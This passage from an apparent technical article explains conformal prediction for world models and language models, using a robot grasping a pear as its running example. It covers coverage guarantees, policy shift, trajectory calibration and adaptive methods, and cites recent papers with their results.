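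The extra 1 in the formula stands for the new case, and it matters when the calibration set is small. With 98 grasps and a target of 99%, the threshold should be the 99th smallest of 98 scores. No such score exists, so the threshold is infinite and the disc covers the whole table.

The 90% coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. An engineer who happens to record 99 easy grasps will get discs that are too small. For continuous scores, the standard deviation of the true coverage across calibration sets is about 3 percentage points with 99 cases and about 1 point with 999.

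### The appeal for large models

Conformal prediction avoids nearly all the extra computation that Bayesian methods require. With the 14-billion-parameter video model discussed earlier, generating 99 calibration clips at 35 passes each takes 3,465 passes. That is about twice the 1,750 passes that the Bayesian planner needed for each action sequence, but the engineer generates the clips only once. Each prediction afterwards takes the usual 35 passes. The engineer doesn't need to retrain the model or have access to its weights.

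The scores also reflect errors from every part of the system, including a tokenizer that discards the film of water on a pear. If wet pears slip out of the gripper, the recorded distances will be larger, and so will the discs.

*The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (Azad, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) calls conformal prediction "ideal for large-scale models" for reasons like these. *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (Zeng, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) presents it as an alternative to computationally intensive Bayesian networks and ensembles. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (Vellore and Jha, 2026) describes conformal prediction's guarantee as especially appealing for transformers, the architecture behind language models.

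Most of the experiments behind this enthusiasm involve choosing from a short list. Vellore and Jha tested text classifiers with at most 355 million parameters. Azad and colleagues tested 18 vision-language models, but on multiple-choice questions, where the algorithm can score every answer in turn. Conformal prediction reached its 90% coverage target in most cases. InternVL3 8B got 90% of school science questions right and needed an average of 1.6 answers per set. On MMMU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options per question, it got 31% right and needed an average of 7.4. The larger sets correctly reflect the model's lower accuracy, but they rule out few answers.

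### Coverage on average and coverage for wet fruit

The guarantee is for marginal coverage, the share of all test cases in which the set contains the truth. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25, as long as they are right for enough of the older patients.

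Similarly, if 10% of the fruit is wet and the discs contain the true position of every dry fruit but of no wet fruit, marginal coverage is exactly 90%. A robot about to grasp a wet pear would then be using a disc that doesn't contain the pear's true position, even though the coverage guarantee holds.

Conditional coverage would mean that the prediction set contains the true outcome 90% of the time for each particular input. Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can achieve this without assumptions about the data. Barber and colleagues restate the result as follows: a method that achieves it for every possible distribution must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input, apart from inputs that recur with positive probability. Intuitively, a robot almost never sees exactly the same image twice, so however much data it has,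 something quite different could happen at the next image, and only an unlimited interval is safe. Assuming that similar images lead to similar outcomes avoids the problem, at least as the data grow without limit, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

Barber and colleagues tried a weaker requirement, coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ within every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of all cases. A crude way to meet it is to use sets that miss the truth in at most $\alpha\delta$ of all cases. Even if every miss falls in one such group, that group's error rate is at most $\alpha$. They proved that no method can do essentially better than this kind of solution. For 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the fruit, the engineer would need 99% coverage overall. With 99 calibration grasps, the threshold is then the largest calibration error, so one phantom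 grasp can determine the size of every disc.

The result is less discouraging if the engineer can name the relevant groups in advance. Calibrating separately on wet fruit gives wet fruit its own 90% guarantee if the robot can tell which fruit is wet and the engineer has recorded at least nine wet grasps, preferably many more. Barber and colleagues also extend split conformal prediction to larger families of groups, such as all sets of similar inputs, with a trade-off that depends on how complex the family is. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that John Cherian and colleagues (2024) developed comparable guarantees for language models, covering different groups of prompts.

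Another option is to divide each error by an estimate of how hard the case is. If the calibrated threshold is then 2, a dry pear with an expected error of 1 cm gets a disc of 2 cm, and a wet one with an expected error of 10 cm gets a disc of 20 cm. This still guarantees only marginal coverage, but it makes the discs larger for harder cases if the difficulty estimate is reasonably accurate. Conformal prediction doesn't supply that estimate, so the engineer has to get it elsewhere.

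### A set that nobody can list

A disc on a table is easy to store, and a planner can check whether any part of it lies beyond the table's edge. A set of videos is much harder to use. The algorithm could score videos by their distance from the prediction in latent space and keep all those within $q$. A program can then quickly check whether a given video belongs to the set. But the planner has to determine whether the pear is in the gripper in *every* video of the set, and there are too many to check one by one. If each of the 390 tokens that Cosmos 3 uses for four frames had just two acceptable values, the set would contain about $10^{117}$ videos.

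Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) make the same point about text in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*. They argue that researchers can define a distance between two texts but have no practical way to describe the set of all texts within a given distance, and better hardware wouldn't change that.

Choosing a score is also difficult. A classifier's score is usually based on the probability the model gives to the true answer, but a diffusion model can't readily calculate the probability of a video. *Conformal Prediction for Generative Models via Adaptive Cluster-Based Density Estimation* (2026) proposes estimating this probability from clusters of generated samples.

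Nobody can list every video or text that belongs in a prediction set, so most methods build the set from samples the model generates. If the right outcome appears in 2% of a model's videos, 50 independent videos miss it with probability $0.98^{50}$, or 36%. Changing the threshold can't add the missing outcome, because a threshold only decides which of the 50 videos to keep. Getting the probability below 10% takes 114 videos, or 3,990 passes at 35 passes per video.

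Some models do worse than that. In CaliBench, all 32 of Veo 3.1's videos of a die roll showed the same number. Even a prediction set that kept every video would contain the result of a fair roll only one time in six.

### Sampling until the set is good enough

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) calibrates the sampling process instead of a threshold on all possible texts. The method draws responses from a language model one at a time. It discards a response if the model assigns it too low a probability or if it is too similar to one already in the set, and otherwise adds it. It stops when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, or after 20 draws.

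The guarantee is weaker than the usual one, but sensible. With probability $1-\delta$ over the choice of calibration data, at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the sets will contain at least one acceptable response. To choose the cut-offs for quality, similarity and stopping, the method tests many combinations on the calibration prompts. With 100 prompts, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, a single combination passes if at most four of its sets contain no acceptable response. If its true failure rate were 10%, four or fewer failures would occur 2.4% of the time, and five or fewer 5.8% of the time. When testing many combinations, the method must also account for the chance that one of them passes by luck.

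Quach and colleagues tried this on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions. The average failure rate never exceeded the target. On trivia, using the model's own probabilities to decide when to stop produced sets less than half as large, on average, as those produced by drawing a fixed number of responses.

However, the method can't guarantee a failure rate below that of keeping all 20 responses. If 15% of questions have no acceptable answer among 20 draws, the method can't meet a 90% target and returns no valid setting. The guarantee still holds if the criterion for an acceptable answer is too strict, but it can fail if the criterion sometimes accepts bad answers. An X-ray report counted as acceptable if a program extracted the same 14 labels from it as from the radiologist's report. To apply the method to videos of grasps, someone would need a judge that rarely mistakes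 a missed grasp for a successful one.

A 2025 method called Generative Prediction Sets reduces the problem to conformal regression, which means predicting a single number with a guaranteed margin. As Noorani and colleagues describe it, the number is how many samples it takes to get a correct one. In the simplest form, the engineer counts the samples needed for each of 99 calibration prompts and uses the 90th smallest count as the threshold. If that is 12, then 12 samples for the next prompt will include a correct answer with probability 90%, by the same proof as before. This avoids the listing problem, but a prompt that the model never answers correctly has an infinite count, and if ten or more of the 99 prompts are like this, the threshold is infinite too.

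Noorani and colleagues deal with such cases by adding an item, "everything else", to the list of answers to stand for every answer the model has not produced. A set that includes this item always contains the right answer but gives almost no information, so they try to include it as rarely as possible. To do this, they estimate the *missing mass*, the probability that the right answer is not yet in the sample.

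The estimate of the missing mass goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If $N_1$ answers have appeared exactly once in $t$ draws, the missing mass is roughly $N_1/t$, because many one-off answers suggest that others are still to come. Suppose a world model generates ten videos. The pear ends up in the gripper in five, to the left of the bowl in two, and in the bowl, on the floor and behind a box in one each. Three outcomes appear once, so the estimate is 0.3. Noorani and colleagues also estimate how much one more draw would reduce the missing mass, as $2N_2/t^2$, where $N_2$ is the number of answers that have appeared exactly twice. Here $N_2 = 1$, so the estimated reduction is 0.02. Their method keeps drawing while this reduction is large enough, which shifts computation from easy or hopeless prompts to those where more draws help.

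Calibration then works like this:

1. An answer in the sample gets a score of 1 minus its estimated probability, so its score is between 0 and 1. "Everything else" gets 2 minus the missing mass, which is between 1 and 2.
2. If the samples for 84 of 99 calibration prompts include the right answer, the 90th smallest score is the sixth smallest among the other 15.
3. For a new prompt, "everything else" enters the set only if the estimated missing mass is at least as high as in that sixth case.

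The table shows how often the sets had to include "everything else". Noorani and colleagues compared their method with conformal language modeling and with SCOPE-Gen, a later variant, after adding the extra item to both. All three used the same average number of draws.

| Task | Target coverage | Conformal language modeling | SCOPE-Gen | Missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming shapes | 60% | 40% | 38% | 7% |
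| School arithmetic | 95% | 70% | 61% | 16% |
| Working out dates | 70% | 32% | 51% | 25% |

These are large improvements, although each task had only 250 or 300 prompts and two of the targets are too low for most safety purposes. The method's coverage was 61%, 95% and 71%, very close to the targets.

For video, the method would first need a way to group the samples. Without grouping, every generated video is unique, so the estimated missing mass is always 1. Noorani and colleagues used a language model to group answers with the same meaning, and a vision-language model could perhaps group videos by where the pear ends up.

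More fundamentally, the estimate describes what the model has yet to generate, which may have little to do with what happens in the world. Veo's 32 die rolls all gave the same result, so no outcome appears exactly once and the estimated missing mass is zero, while the true value is 5/6. Calibrating on real rolls would still preserve the guarantee, but the sets would be useless. Most real results would be missing from the samples and get the maximum score of 2, which would raise the threshold to 2 and make every set include "everything else".

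### Removing doubtful claims

Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) found a way to describe an enormous set in a few words. A short description is true of more possible futures than a detailed one, so deleting a claim from a text has the same effect as enlarging a prediction set. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) describes the method as replacing prediction sets with sets of claims that the true answer implies.

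The method, conformal factuality, splits a response into separate claims and gives each a confidence. Applied to a written prediction of a grasp, it might produce "the banana stays on the table" (0.95), "the gripper closes" (0.90) and "the pear is in the gripper" (0.72). If a recording shows that the gripper missed, only the last claim is false, and a cut-off just above 0.72 would have removed it. For each of 99 recorded grasps, the engineer finds the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim, then takes the 90th smallest of these cut-offs. If that is 0.80, the system deletes every claim with a confidence below 0.80 from later predictions, and there is a 90% probability that all the claims left in the next prediction are true.

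The guarantee doesn't require anything to be left. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, point out that the usual measure counts an empty answer as fully factual. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) separates the two ways of succeeding:

$$\Pr(\text{no false claim})=\Pr(\text{empty})+\Pr(\text{not empty})\times\Pr(\text{no false claim}\mid\text{not empty})$$

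A system that leaves 90% of its answers empty and makes a false claim in half of the rest achieves 95%.

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how many claims remain after filtering when a language model answers questions using several rounds of Wikipedia searches. Without filtering, 56% to 76% of the answers were fully supported, depending on the model and the set of questions. Filtering with a 95% target raised that share to 96–97%, but kept only 4% to 31% of the claims and left 49% to 90% of the answers empty. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini on two sets of questions.

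| Target | Natural Questions: not empty | Of these, fully supported | TriviaQA: not empty | Of these, fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64.6% | 70.3% | 92.6% | 80.7% |
| 90% | 32.0% | 73.9% | 78.0% | 89.5% |
| 95% | 9.7% | 71.7% | 48.4% | 95.1% |

On Natural Questions, whose questions come from real searches, a stricter target barely improved the reliability of the surviving answers. Almost all of the gain came from answers the filter left blank. On TriviaQA, stricter targets did make the surviving answers more reliable, and nearly half of the answers survived even at 95%.

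The experiment uses only 60 questions per set, half of them for calibration. With 30 calibration cases and a target of 95%, the rule picks the highest of the 30 cut-offs, so a single bad answer determines how much the system deletes. More calibration data would make the filter less erratic and probably a little less severe, but it wouldn't help much where the confidence scores fail to separate true claims from false ones.

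Chen and colleagues tested the guarantee under worse conditions. When they calibrated on claims written by GPT-4 and then filtered the output of other models, factuality could fall below the target, especially on mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the calibration data restored the target but left many more answers empty. More encouragingly, a small model trained to check whether a text supports a claim scored claims at least as well as language models that need over 100 times the computation.

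For a world model, the filter also tends to delete useful claims. WorldOracle's models predict the arm much better than the object, so the filter would keep claims about the arm, and "the pear is in the gripper" would be among the first claims it removed. The remaining description might well be true, but the planner could already infer most of it from the list of actions.

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) chooses among complete answers instead of deleting parts of them. The method generates 20 answers to each prompt and multiplies the confidences of the claims in each answer, so five claims at 0.95 give 0.77. It then picks at random from the answers whose product exceeds a calibrated cut-off. "I don't know" is always one of the choices and has a weight of 0.1, while the 20 answers share the remaining 0.9 equally. If four of the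 20 pass, their combined weight is 0.18, and the system declines to answer with probability $0.1/0.28$, or 36%. If none pass, it always declines.

Emmenegger and colleagues compared this method with Mohri and Hashimoto's filter on 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems. Both methods met their targets. In mathematics, where each step depends on the one before, the filter left many solutions incomplete at targets of 60% and above. The new method gave complete solutions more often, though it declined more of the harder problems. In biographies the advantage was less clear. When refusals were counted, the language model used as a judge rated the filtered texts higher, and when the new method did answer, its texts were slightly more likely to contain errors.

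Their approach seems better suited to video than deleting claims is, because cutting the pear out of a clip would leave no prediction of the grasp. But it also depends on the samples. If all 20 clips show the phantom grasp, it can at best return no prediction.

### Intervals for pixels and for positions

Eliahu Horwitz and Yedid Hoshen (2022) and Jacopo Teneggi and colleagues (2023) have also applied conformal methods to diffusion models for images, giving each pixel its own interval of values. The resulting set is easy to store as two images, one with the lowest plausible value of every pixel and one with the highest. Quach and colleagues, who cite both papers, note that such intervals don't carry over to language.

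These intervals discard the relations between pixels. If a pear will end up either in the gripper or on the table, the intervals in both places must range from the colour of the background to that of the pear. The set then also includes pictures with two pears, no pears or half-transparent pears, so a planner that had to prepare for every picture in the set would have to prepare for events that cannot happen.

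A guarantee that 90% of pixels fall within their intervals could hold in every frame and still leave out the pear, which fills less than 1% of the picture. Using the largest pixel error in each frame as the score would extend the guarantee to all the pixels at once. But a pear in the wrong place produces a very large error, so the intervals would allow almost any colour anywhere.

The disc around the pear's predicted position has none of these problems. It comes from the same generated video, but it covers the only quantity the planner uses, and 99 recorded grasps are enough to calibrate it. This is probably the most practical use of conformal prediction with current world models. The engineer has to know in advance which quantities matter, and a rollout can still go wrong in a way that nobody thought to measure. Each quantity also uses up part of the permitted error. For example, calibrating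 the final positions of the pear and a nearby glass at 95% each is enough to cover both with 90% probability.

### What the size of a set measures

People often interpret a large prediction set as a sign that the model is uncertain. *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues, 2026) investigates what kind of uncertainty this is by comparing split conformal prediction with full conformal prediction, an older version that takes much more computation. Full conformal prediction doesn't set calibration data aside. For each possible answer to a new case, it adds the case to the data with that answer, fine-tunes the model, and checks whether the answer now looks plausible compared with those in the rest of the data.

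Fine-tuning has opposite effects on the size of the set. The model learns from the calibration data, which makes its sets smaller. It also bends towards whatever answer it has just seen for the new case, which lets wrong answers in. Zargarbashi and colleagues call this tendency to bend *formability* and prove that, for a Bayesian model, it is tied exactly to epistemic uncertainty:

$$\text{variance of the plausible models' predictions}=w\,\Phi$$

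Here $w$ is the probability the model assigns to an answer, and $\Phi$ is how much that probability rises after the model sees the answer once.

We can check the formula on the pairs of grasp models from earlier. If one model predicts success with probability 1 and the other with probability 0, and both are equally plausible, then $w=0.5$. A single success rules out the second model and raises the forecast to 1, so $\Phi=0.5$ and the product is 0.25, which is the variance of 1 and 0. If both models predict 0.5, a success leaves the forecast at 0.5, and both sides of the formula are zero. A slippery pear and an unfamiliar one can have the same forecast but very different formability.

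Split conformal prediction never fine-tunes the model, so it can't make this distinction. An average forecast of 0.5 leads to the same set in both cases, and an engineer can't tell from the set's size whether more training data would help. Full conformal prediction contains some of that information, but computing it would require a separate round of fine-tuning for every possible outcome of every grasp. Zargarbashi and colleagues also estimate formability directly, and in many of their tests this estimate measured epistemic uncertainty as well as the best existing methods. Their comparisons of split and full conformal prediction used small photographs and a network of scientific papers, where the list of possible answers is short.

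The prediction set can also depend on which of several plausible networks the engineer uses. Zeng and colleagues drew several image classifiers from the same approximate posterior and got different conformal sets for the same photograph. Each classifier's sets can still satisfy the 90% guarantee, because that guarantee holds on average over photographs. To combine the classifiers, they ranked each answer by how consistently it came near the top across the networks and used that rank as the nonconformity score. This kept the coverage and gave smaller sets when the networks disagreed in informative ways.

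They made the networks by training 1,800 small adapters on a fixed image classifier, which took about half an hour on a single graphics processor. A few adapters for a video model might therefore be practical to train too, and conformal calibration would correct for the errors they all inherit from the base model, at least on average. The ranking still needs a list of possible answers, so someone would first have to reduce each video to an outcome such as "held" or "dropped".

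## Conformal coverage when a policy or planner chooses the inputs

The 90% guarantee for the disc around a pear's predicted position holds only if the new grasp could equally well have been one of the recorded grasps. That condition usually fails in use. A person operated the robot during the recordings, but a trained policy or a planner now chooses the movements, and it may move the arm faster or approach the fruit from other angles. The world model and the physics are the same, but the model's errors may be larger on these new movements.

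Suppose the operator moved the arm fast in 10% of grasps, the new policy moves it fast in 50%, and the model's error is always larger for fast movements than for slow ones. Of 99 recorded grasps, 89 are slow and 10 are fast, so the 90th smallest error is the smallest of the fast ones. A disc of that size contains the pear after every slow grasp but after only one fast grasp in 11. Coverage under the new policy is therefore about 55%.

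### Reweighting the recorded errors

If the engineer knows how the two policies differ, the old recordings can still give a valid disc. The derivation is short.

1. Under the old policy, the probability of meeting a state $s$, taking an action $a$ and then observing $y$ is $d_{\text{old}}(s)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,K(y\mid s,a)$. Here $d$ is how often each state comes up, $\pi$ is the policy, and $K$ is the world's response.
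2. The new policy changes $d$ and $\pi$. Physics is the same, so $K$ is too.
3. Dividing the new probability by the old one cancels $K$:

$$w(s,a)=\frac{d_{\text{new}}(s)}{d_{\text{old}}(s)}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}$$

The weight $w$ has a state part and an action part. Neither depends on the outcome, so the engineer can calculate $w$ before the gripper moves. If both policies face the same states, only the action part remains. In the example, a fast grasp has a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$, and a slow one has a weight of $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$.

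*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) showed how to use such weights. In ordinary conformal prediction, each of the 100 scores is equally likely to belong to the new grasp, but after the shift, that probability is proportional to the score's weight. The algorithm therefore adds up the weights of the recorded errors, from the smallest error upward, until it reaches 90% of the total. The total includes the weight of the new grasp, whose error counts as infinite because it is not yet known.

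For a new fast grasp, the weights add up to 104.4, with 49.4 from the slow recordings, 50 from the fast ones and 5 from the new grasp. Ninety per cent of that is 94.0, which the algorithm reaches at the ninth of the ten fast errors. A new slow grasp gives the same threshold. The disc now contains the pear after all slow grasps and nine in 11 fast ones, so overall coverage is about 91%.

The correction makes the recordings less informative, because ten of them now carry half the weight. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

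$$\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which is 36 here instead of 99. There is also a limit to how unusual a new grasp can be. If its weight were above about 11, it would make up more than a tenth of the total, and the disc would be infinite.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of test cases without a shift and 82.2% with one. Using the true weights brought coverage back to 90.8%, though coverage varied more from trial to trial.

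### A test on a robot world model

An engineer rarely knows the true weights, and the state part is especially hard to calculate. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, estimate both parts together by training a classifier to tell whether a state-action pair came from the old policy or the new one. If the training data contains equally many pairs from each policy, and the classifier gives a pair probability $h$ of coming from the new one, the estimated weight is $h/(1-h)$. The classifier doesn't need any outcomes. They prove that errors in the weights can reduce coverage by at most the total variation distance between the new policy's true distribution and the one the estimated weights imply.

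They tested this on DINO-WM, a released world model that predicts image features instead of pixels, and kept its parameters frozen. The data were 192 one-step transitions from 15 episodes in which a real Franka robot arm picked, pushed or folded things. For each transition, the model received two camera frames and the arm's movement. The nonconformity score was the distance between the predicted and actual features of the next frame. This distance correlated strongly with the size of the arm's movement (0.80).

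Mittal and Gupta then constructed a shift by resampling. They ranked the transitions by size of movement and scaled the ranks to run from −1 to 1. They drew calibration data with probabilities proportional to $e^{-\lambda g}$ and test data with probabilities proportional to $e^{\lambda g}$, where $g$ is the scaled rank. With a larger $\lambda$, calibration uses mostly small movements and testing mostly large ones. They repeated each test 50 times, with 500 calibration draws and 10,000 test draws, and targeted 90% coverage.

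| Shift $\lambda$ | Ordinary sets | True weights | Learned weights | Learned weights, capped at 5 | Effective sample size (learned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 0.5 | 81.6% | 90.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 1 | 69.0% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| 1.5 | 55.0% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

At the strongest shift, nominal 90% sets contain the truth only slightly more than half the time, even though the model is unchanged. The learned weights bring coverage back close to 90% by increasing the radius of the sets from 0.94 to 1.28.

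Capping large weights, or clipping, is a common way to keep a few recordings from dominating. At the strongest shift, clipping raised the effective sample size from 73 to 125 but cut coverage from 90.9% to 83.8%, so the effective sample size alone would have been misleading. Coverage fell because the capped weights correspond to a policy that makes fewer large movements than the real one, so the sets are calibrated for the wrong policy.

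The experiment is convincing evidence that a change of policy alone can ruin coverage, but weaker evidence that learned weights would work as well on a robot in use. The classifier received only the one number that defined the shift, and logistic regression has the right form for a shift built this way. Given whole camera images, a classifier might separate the two policies by something irrelevant, such as the lighting, and produce extreme weights. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out that the weighted method needs the high-dimensional likelihood ratio to be exact or well approximated. The test draws also came from the same 192 transitions as the calibration draws, so the experiment did not test coverage on new scenes.

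Two conditions in the proof also limit where the method applies. One is that $K$ stays the same. If the new policy runs in a kitchen where more of the fruit is wet, and the camera can't detect the water, the same image and movement lead to different outcomes, and the weights can't correct for that.

The other condition is shared support, meaning that the old policy must sometimes have done whatever the new one does. The recorded errors give no information about movements the operator never made. If a planner always picks the single best-looking movement, the ratio doesn't exist, because an operator whose movements vary continuously will almost never have made exactly that one. The engineer could add some randomness to the planner's choices, or calculate the weights from a coarse feature such as speed. The second option works only if the old and new movements at a given speed have similar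 errors.

### Letting the sets choose the policy

So far the new policy has been fixed before calibration, but an engineer may want to calibrate several candidates and deploy the least conservative one that looks safe. *Conformal Policy Control* warns that this voids the guarantee, because the selection favours policies whose risk the calibration data happen to understate. If 20 candidates are equally risky, the lowest risk estimate among them is probably due to luck. A planner makes a similar choice at every step, and it also tends to select inputs where the model is wrong.

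The paper's remedy starts from a policy already known to be safe. It limits the ratio of the new policy's probability of taking an action to the safe policy's, and uses data from the safe policy to choose the limit. The search begins with a limit so strict that the robot practically follows the safe policy, then relaxes it while the estimated risk, with a margin for the finite sample, stays below the target. The limit also prevents the enormous weights that make prediction sets infinite. The experiments cover medical questions, active learning and the design of biological molecules. To apply the method to a robot, the engineer would need the planner's probability for each action, which many planners don't supply.

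Repeated adaptation makes the guarantee harder still to maintain, because a robot that learns from each grasp chooses the next one based on all the earlier ones. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) proved in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* that weights restoring the guarantee exist even then. Computing these weights generally requires knowing the joint probability of the data and summing it over every possible order, and 99 recorded grasps and a new one have about $10^{158}$ orders. They also derived practical versions for agents that choose their own inputs, provided that the world's response to each input stays the same.

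### From single steps to whole trajectories

Mittal and Gupta's guarantee covers one prediction step, but a planner relies on a rollout of many steps. The steps of an episode are not exchangeable. If the pear slips at step 12, the errors at steps 13 and 14 will probably be large too, so 50 steps from each of 100 episodes provide less evidence than 5,000 independent steps would.

The usual solution is to treat each trajectory as a single case. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) states that errors within a trajectory may depend on each other in any way, as long as the calibration trajectories and the new one are exchangeable. The calibration trajectories should also be rollouts in which the model receives its own predictions as input, because errors measured one step ahead from real frames would not include the error that accumulates over a rollout.

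Covering the whole path is much harder than covering each step separately. If each of 50 steps has 90% coverage and the misses are independent, the true path stays inside all 50 sets only 0.5% of the time.

A union bound fixes this without assuming independence. The probability of at least one miss is at most the sum of the miss probabilities at each step, so allowing 0.2% at each of 50 steps keeps the overall error rate at or below 10%. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) uses this approach. At 99.8% coverage per step, the conformal threshold is finite only if $\lceil 0.998\,(n+1)\rceil\le n$, which requires at least 499 calibration trajectories. With exactly 499, the radius at each step is the largest calibration error at that step. For a rollout of 220 rounds, like the two-minute one described earlier for Cosmos 3, the same 10% overall rate requires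 at least 2,199 trajectories.

The alternative is to score each trajectory by its worst step:

$$R=\max_{t}\,\|y_t-\hat y_t\|$$

With 99 trajectories, the 90th smallest of their worst-step errors gives a radius that covers the whole of a new trajectory with 90% probability. This coverage level requires at least nine trajectories, however long they are. The method needs fewer trajectories than a union bound because errors at different steps are dependent. A trajectory that goes wrong often does so at many steps in a row, and the worst-step score counts it once, whereas the union bound allots part of the 10% error probability to each step separately.

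The drawback is that every step gets the same radius. Suppose the typical error grows by 0.2 cm per step, to 10 cm at step 50, and the calibrated radius is 18 cm. The set for the first step extends 18 cm in every direction, although the typical error there is only 0.2 cm. A planner that had to keep the arm clear of a nearby glass would reject almost every first move.

*Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) weights each step's error before taking the maximum, and chooses the weights to make the sets small. In the example, dividing each step's error by its typical size would give a radius of 0.36 cm at the first step and 18 cm at the last if the threshold were 1.8. The engineer has to choose the weights on one part of the calibration data and the threshold on another, because reusing the same trajectories would break exchangeability. Ma,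 Kantaros and colleagues adopt this score in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) because they find union bounds can be overly conservative.

Another option is to calibrate a single step and calculate how the error grows. Bakhtiaridoust, Baumann and Deka (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction*, use the one-step threshold as the error added at each step in the earlier bound on compounding error. They compared the resulting sets with those of other methods over five steps of a simulated rotating system. Keeping the one-step radius throughout quickly lost coverage, while the worst-step method kept coverage but produced much larger sets. Their method fell between the two.

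The threshold after many steps depends heavily on $L$, the factor by which the model can amplify an error at each step. A one-step threshold of 1 mm grows to 8.5 cm after 50 steps with $L=1.02$, and to 45 metres with $L=1.2$. A large video model of scenes with contact may well have a worst-case $L$ above 1.2, so the approach seems better suited to small models that engineers can train to keep $L$ low.

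*Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models* (2026) calculates how many steps a rollout can run before its error exceeds a chosen tolerance, rather than how wide the sets must be. The method estimates an error curve for each test case and finds the smallest factor by which the curve must grow so that the predicted horizon does not exceed the measured one. A conformal threshold on these factors then makes the horizon conservative in, say, 90% of cases. A planner could use this horizon to limit its plans to, for example, 12 steps. The guarantee covers only cases like those in the test set.

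### Trajectories under a new policy

Scoring whole trajectories solves the problem of dependent steps but not the change of policy. In principle, the engineer can weight trajectories too. If both policies start from the same states, a trajectory's weight is the product of the action ratios at all its steps. The variance of these products can grow quickly as trajectories get longer.

Suppose the share of fast movements rises only from 10% to 20%, with an independent choice at each step. The effective sample size is roughly $n$ divided by the average squared weight. That average is 10/9 for one step and $(10/9)^{50}$, or about 194, for 50 steps, so 499 recorded trajectories would have an effective sample size of two or three. Weighting whole trajectories is therefore practical only for short rollouts or very small changes in policy.

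Several recent methods for world models assume that the problem is small. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) calibrates at the trajectory level and assumes that the calibration and test trajectories are exchangeable. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) calibrates on transitions from expert demonstrations, on the grounds that the transitions met during planning are similar. This may hold if the planner imitates the experts closely, but probably not if it improves on them. The calibration set also comes from the same demonstrations that trained the models, and models usually make smaller errors on their training data than on new data.

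The more reliable remedy is to run the new policy on the robot and record new trajectories, which need no weights. Ninety-nine episodes of two minutes each take a little over three hours. The policy has to be safe enough to run for that long, and the engineer must record again after every substantial change. If the planner starts using the new prediction sets to choose its actions, that also changes the policy.

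### Adjusting the sets during use

Adaptive conformal inference does without exchangeability by correcting itself as outcomes arrive. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error rate $\alpha$ with a working value $\alpha_t$ and update it after each prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the truth and 0 if it didn't, and $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target miss rate of 10% and $\gamma=0.005$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. Each hit raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

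For any sequence of data whatsoever, the number of misses $m$ after $T$ steps satisfies

$$\Big|\frac{m}{T}-\alpha\Big|\;\le\;\frac1T\Big(1+\frac{c}{\gamma}\Big)$$

where $c$ is the larger of $\alpha_1$ and $1-\alpha_1$.

The proof relies on $\alpha_t$ never getting far outside the range from 0 to 1. Once it falls below 0, the set includes every possible outcome and can't miss, so $\alpha_t$ rises again. The reverse happens above 1. Summing the updates then shows that the fraction of misses over many steps must be close to the target rate, even if the policy or the physics changes.

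With these settings, and starting from $\alpha_1=0.1$, the right-hand side is $181/T$. After 50 steps it is 3.62, which restricts nothing because a share of misses can't exceed 1. It takes 1,810 steps to guarantee that the share is within 10 percentage points of the target, and 18,100 to guarantee one point. A larger $\gamma$ reduces the number of steps needed but makes the sets vary more in size.

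Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks, where it kept coverage near 90% through the 2008 financial crisis. A stock forecaster gets a new outcome every trading day and can continue after a bad one. But if a robot knocks a glass off a table, nine good predictions don't undo the damage, even though they bring average coverage to 90%.

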